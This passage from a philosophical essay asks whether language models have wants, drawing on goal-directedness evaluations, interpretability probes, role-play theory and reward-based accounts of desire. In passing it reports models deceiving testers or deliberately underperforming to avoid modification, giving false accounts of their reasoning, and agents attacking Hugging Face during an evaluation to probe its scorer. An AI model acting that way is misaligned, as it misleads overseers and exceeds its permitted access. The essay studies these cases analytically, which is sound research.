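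A low score can also reflect a lack of ability. A very hungry mouse with a poor sense of smell might go the wrong way a fifth of the time. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), by Tom Everitt and colleagues, tries to separate ability from goal-directedness by measuring how much of its ability a model uses for the goal it has been set. The researchers gave models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic four tasks that involved gathering information, mental effort and carrying out a plan. They used smaller tasks to estimate what each model was capable of, then measured how well it did when it had to combine its abilities.

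Suppose a model would score 20 points on a task by acting at random and 80 by making full use of its abilities. If it scores 65, it has achieved (65 − 20)/(80 − 20), or three-quarters, of the possible improvement over chance. Everitt and colleagues found that most of the models they tested did not make full use of their abilities. Encouraging the models to try harder made only a moderate difference.

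This doesn't show that the models lacked wants. Students who want to pass an exam often study less than they could. Everitt and colleagues point out that many ethical principles require people not to use every means to an end, so a model might hold back because of some other aim. The result covers only models available by early 2025. Agents now complete much longer programming tasks, so newer ones might use more of their ability.

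Even if a model put full effort into a task, that would not show which goal it was pursuing. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that success at a task becomes weaker evidence of a system's goals as systems become more capable. A system with a goal its developers would dislike may still be helpful because that serves its goal for now. The paper mentions evidence that models sometimes deceive their testers or deliberately do badly, arguably to avoid modification. It therefore combines tests of behaviour with evidence from inside the model.

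### Reading goals from the inside

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes an ambitious way to get such evidence, which he calls thought logging. A separate program would examine an AI system's workings and keep a running list of its most important beliefs and goals. In his example, the log of a chess program lists, in order, the goal of winning, a judgment with 0.8 confidence that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself.

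Such a log has to record which ideas are active in the system and whether each is part of a belief or a goal. If a model's activity represents a war, it matters a great deal whether the model believes that a war has started or has the goal of starting one.

Probes work best for beliefs, because researchers can check the results against the facts. Li and colleagues knew what was on the Othello board, so they could train their probes on the right answers. Nobody has a comparable record of a model's goals. Chalmers says it is not obvious how to extend the method to goals without independent information about them.

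Mazeika and colleagues come closest to doing this. They trained probes to predict, from a model's inner activity, the utilities they had worked out from its choices. In larger models, the probes predicted the choices almost as well as the utilities did, so something inside these models correlates with what they choose. But the researchers worked out those utilities from the models' answers to A-or-B questions. If the question format produced some of those answers, the probes learned to predict the format's effects.

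Researchers can also examine what a pattern of activity does. Chalmers describes how researchers found a pattern in the model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they amplified it, the model talked about the bridge obsessively. This shows that the pattern affects behaviour, but not that the model wants anything to do with the bridge. The researchers found another pattern that was active when the model flattered people. As Chalmers points out, a model can flatter people without having the goal of flattering them.

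Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning often mentions goals, but Chalmers warns that it can be a poor guide to what happens inside the model. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues found that models often gave false explanations of their own answers.

Even a complete log wouldn't settle who is right about wanting, because Chalmers uses "goal" broadly enough to include a thermostat's goal of reaching 70 degrees. He does this so that researchers can study an AI system's goals without first agreeing about whether it has a mind. He thinks that "desire" has several meanings and that disputes about which is the real one are at least partly about words.

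Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that anyone could write the log by looking only at a model's insides. One of their arguments is that believing something differs from accepting it for some purpose. A lawyer may accept for the length of a trial that her client is innocent, without believing it. She would say the same things in court either way. To tell whether she believes it, we would have to see what she does elsewhere, such as whether she would let the client look after her children. A probe that detects what a model treats as true could be detecting either belief or acceptance.

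Friedman and Duede make a similar argument about plans. When Claude writes a rhyming couplet, researchers can find activity that represents a possible last word before the model reaches the end of the line. Sometimes the model settles on one word while another rhyme continues to influence the line. The philosopher Iwan Williams takes this as a sign that the model isn't committed to the first word in the way a person is committed to an intention. Friedman and Duede reply that people often keep a second plan open and let it affect how they carry out the first. Researchers could test whether the second rhyme is a fallback by stopping the model from using the first word and seeing whether it switches easily to the other.

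Goldstein and Levinstein are more optimistic about studying a model's internal activity, because researchers have complete access to it but only limited evidence about the model's behaviour. Friedman and Duede reply that complete access may be neither necessary nor sufficient. They recommend observing how models behave when researchers vary their training, instructions, prompt wording, tools, and the amount of the conversation available to them.

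Their examples support the claim that behaviour is needed to interpret an inner state, but not that behaviour is enough. A model that could recognise tests might behave well in every test anyone devised, and evidence from inside the model might reveal this. The most convincing evidence for a want would probably combine behavioural and internal evidence.

### Whose wants would a character's be?

In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds suggest thinking of a chatbot as playing a character. The model learned from text by and about a huge number of people, and it can continue a conversation in the voice of almost any of them. So far we have instead treated a model as one thing that either has a want or lacks it.

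In a fair game of twenty questions, a person thinks of an object at the start. A chatbot may say that it has done so, but if the user regenerates its final answer, it may name a different object that fits all its earlier replies just as well. The model may therefore never have chosen an object, even though the character it was playing had one in mind.

The same could be true of wants. If a chatbot says it longs to see Venice, the longing may belong only to the character it is playing, just as Hamlet, not the actor, wants revenge on Claudius. We don't usually think a fictional character's wants exist anywhere.

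The comparison with the theatre fails when the model has tools. An actor who plays a poisoner doesn't poison anyone, but a model that plays a determined travel agent can buy real tickets. If it finds another train when the first is full, then we can predict what happens in the world by saying that it wants to book the trip. A defender of the pattern view has no reason to call such a want fictional. It would belong to the model, its instructions and its tools together, like the want of the boat-building system.

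Goldstein and Levinstein reply similarly to the objection about instability, suggesting that each session with a model may create a different agent. One agent writes poetry on Monday, and another wants to beat you at chess on Tuesday and has no interest in poetry. Differences between sessions would then be no more troubling than differences between two people. But this reply works only if each agent is fairly stable. If reversing the order of a survey's answers were enough to create a new agent with new preferences, ascribing preferences to these agents would hardly help us predict anything.

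They also suggest that one goal, such as pleasing the user, might lie behind all the model's performances, much as an actor might want applause whatever part he plays. Almost any answer can look like an attempt to please somebody. To test the idea, researchers could set up conversations in which the model can please the user only by going against its character's stated aims, and predict beforehand what it will do.

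Some evidence suggests that models don't keep to a character very well. Khan and colleagues asked models to answer survey questions as people from 15 countries would. On average, the models' answers differed from people's answers 6.14 times as much as the answers from different countries differed from one another. Better prompts, which included examples of real answers, reduced this ratio to 1.94. So the instructions left many of the character's opinions undetermined. This could mean that the model has opinions of its own that affect its answers, or only that its answers are erratic.

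Butlin holds that agents get goals from a history of reward, which gives another way to decide whether a want belongs to the model or to the character it plays. If developers reward a model for completing tasks whichever character it plays, completing them is the model's own goal. If the model has learned to play an ambitious character only by predicting text about ambitious people, the ambition isn't a goal of the model in Butlin's sense.

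### What would make a reported motive true?

In August 2026 METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, published a report on OpenAI agents that had attacked the company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. The attack surprised the people who built the agents. METR wrote that it seemed motivated mainly by understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, not by stealing the answer keys.

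OpenAI's surprise is not evidence for this motive, because OpenAI would have been just as surprised if the agents had wanted the answers. Accepting METR's explanation requires a reason to prefer it to the alternatives. The agents might have wanted a high score and investigated the scorer only to get one. They might have been playing the part of a hacker. Or they might have been following some simpler rule they had learned, with no want that explains the attack.

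On the pattern view, METR's explanation is true if it predicts the behaviour of such agents better than rival explanations do. Researchers could run copies of the agents in a sealed simulation and give some of them the answer keys at the start. If these agents still investigated the scorer, that would support METR's explanation. Other copies could receive a full description of the scorer. If they then lost interest in it, that would be consistent with their having wanted to understand it. If they immediately used the description to get more points, they more likely wanted the score all along, though they could still have wanted to understand the scorer as a means to it, just as Nora wants to find the kettle. The difference matters in practice because better protection for the answer keys would do little to stop agents that were interested in the scorer.

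Under Bennett's unity condition, the evidence would support the want if the agents used several unrelated ways of learning how the scorer worked, and would count against it if a single rule, such as searching for any file with "score" in its name, covered all their investigations.

Someone who thinks a want is an inner state that drives action would look for a state that represented the scorer as something to find out about. Evidence for the want would be stronger if changing this state redirected the agents' searches, plans and messages together, and weaker if it altered only what they wrote about their aims. The agents' written reasoning would help show where to look, but Turpin's experiments are a reason not to accept it as a true account of their aims.

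For Dretske and Butlin, the records of the agents' training would matter most. The want would have the right kind of history if those records showed that agents had often earned more reward after working out how a scorer operated, and that this had strengthened whatever made them investigate. It would not if they had only learned to imitate stories about hackers. Tan's version of the reward theory also requires something to act as a reward for the agents now. If nothing they discovered could produce a learning signal, they wouldn't want to discover it, however hard they tried. On Pober's version, it would be enough if a stored prediction that the discovery would be rewarding guided what they did.

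None of these findings would satisfy someone who thinks that wanting requires feeling. Mogensen's account suggests that weak evidence of such wanting might come from finding a state that works as an emotion does in animals, perhaps by monitoring the system's own condition and changing what it attends to. If researchers found no such state, the agents could still have had what he calls a behavioural desire to understand the scorer, but the prospect of understanding it wouldn't have appealed to them. If the emotion also has to be conscious, no available test could show that they had it.

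On the organism view, METR's explanation is literally true only if the agents themselves had something at stake in the attack. They had nothing at stake if the same model was available afterwards, unchanged by what they did or failed to find out. Agents that had to maintain themselves might have something at stake.
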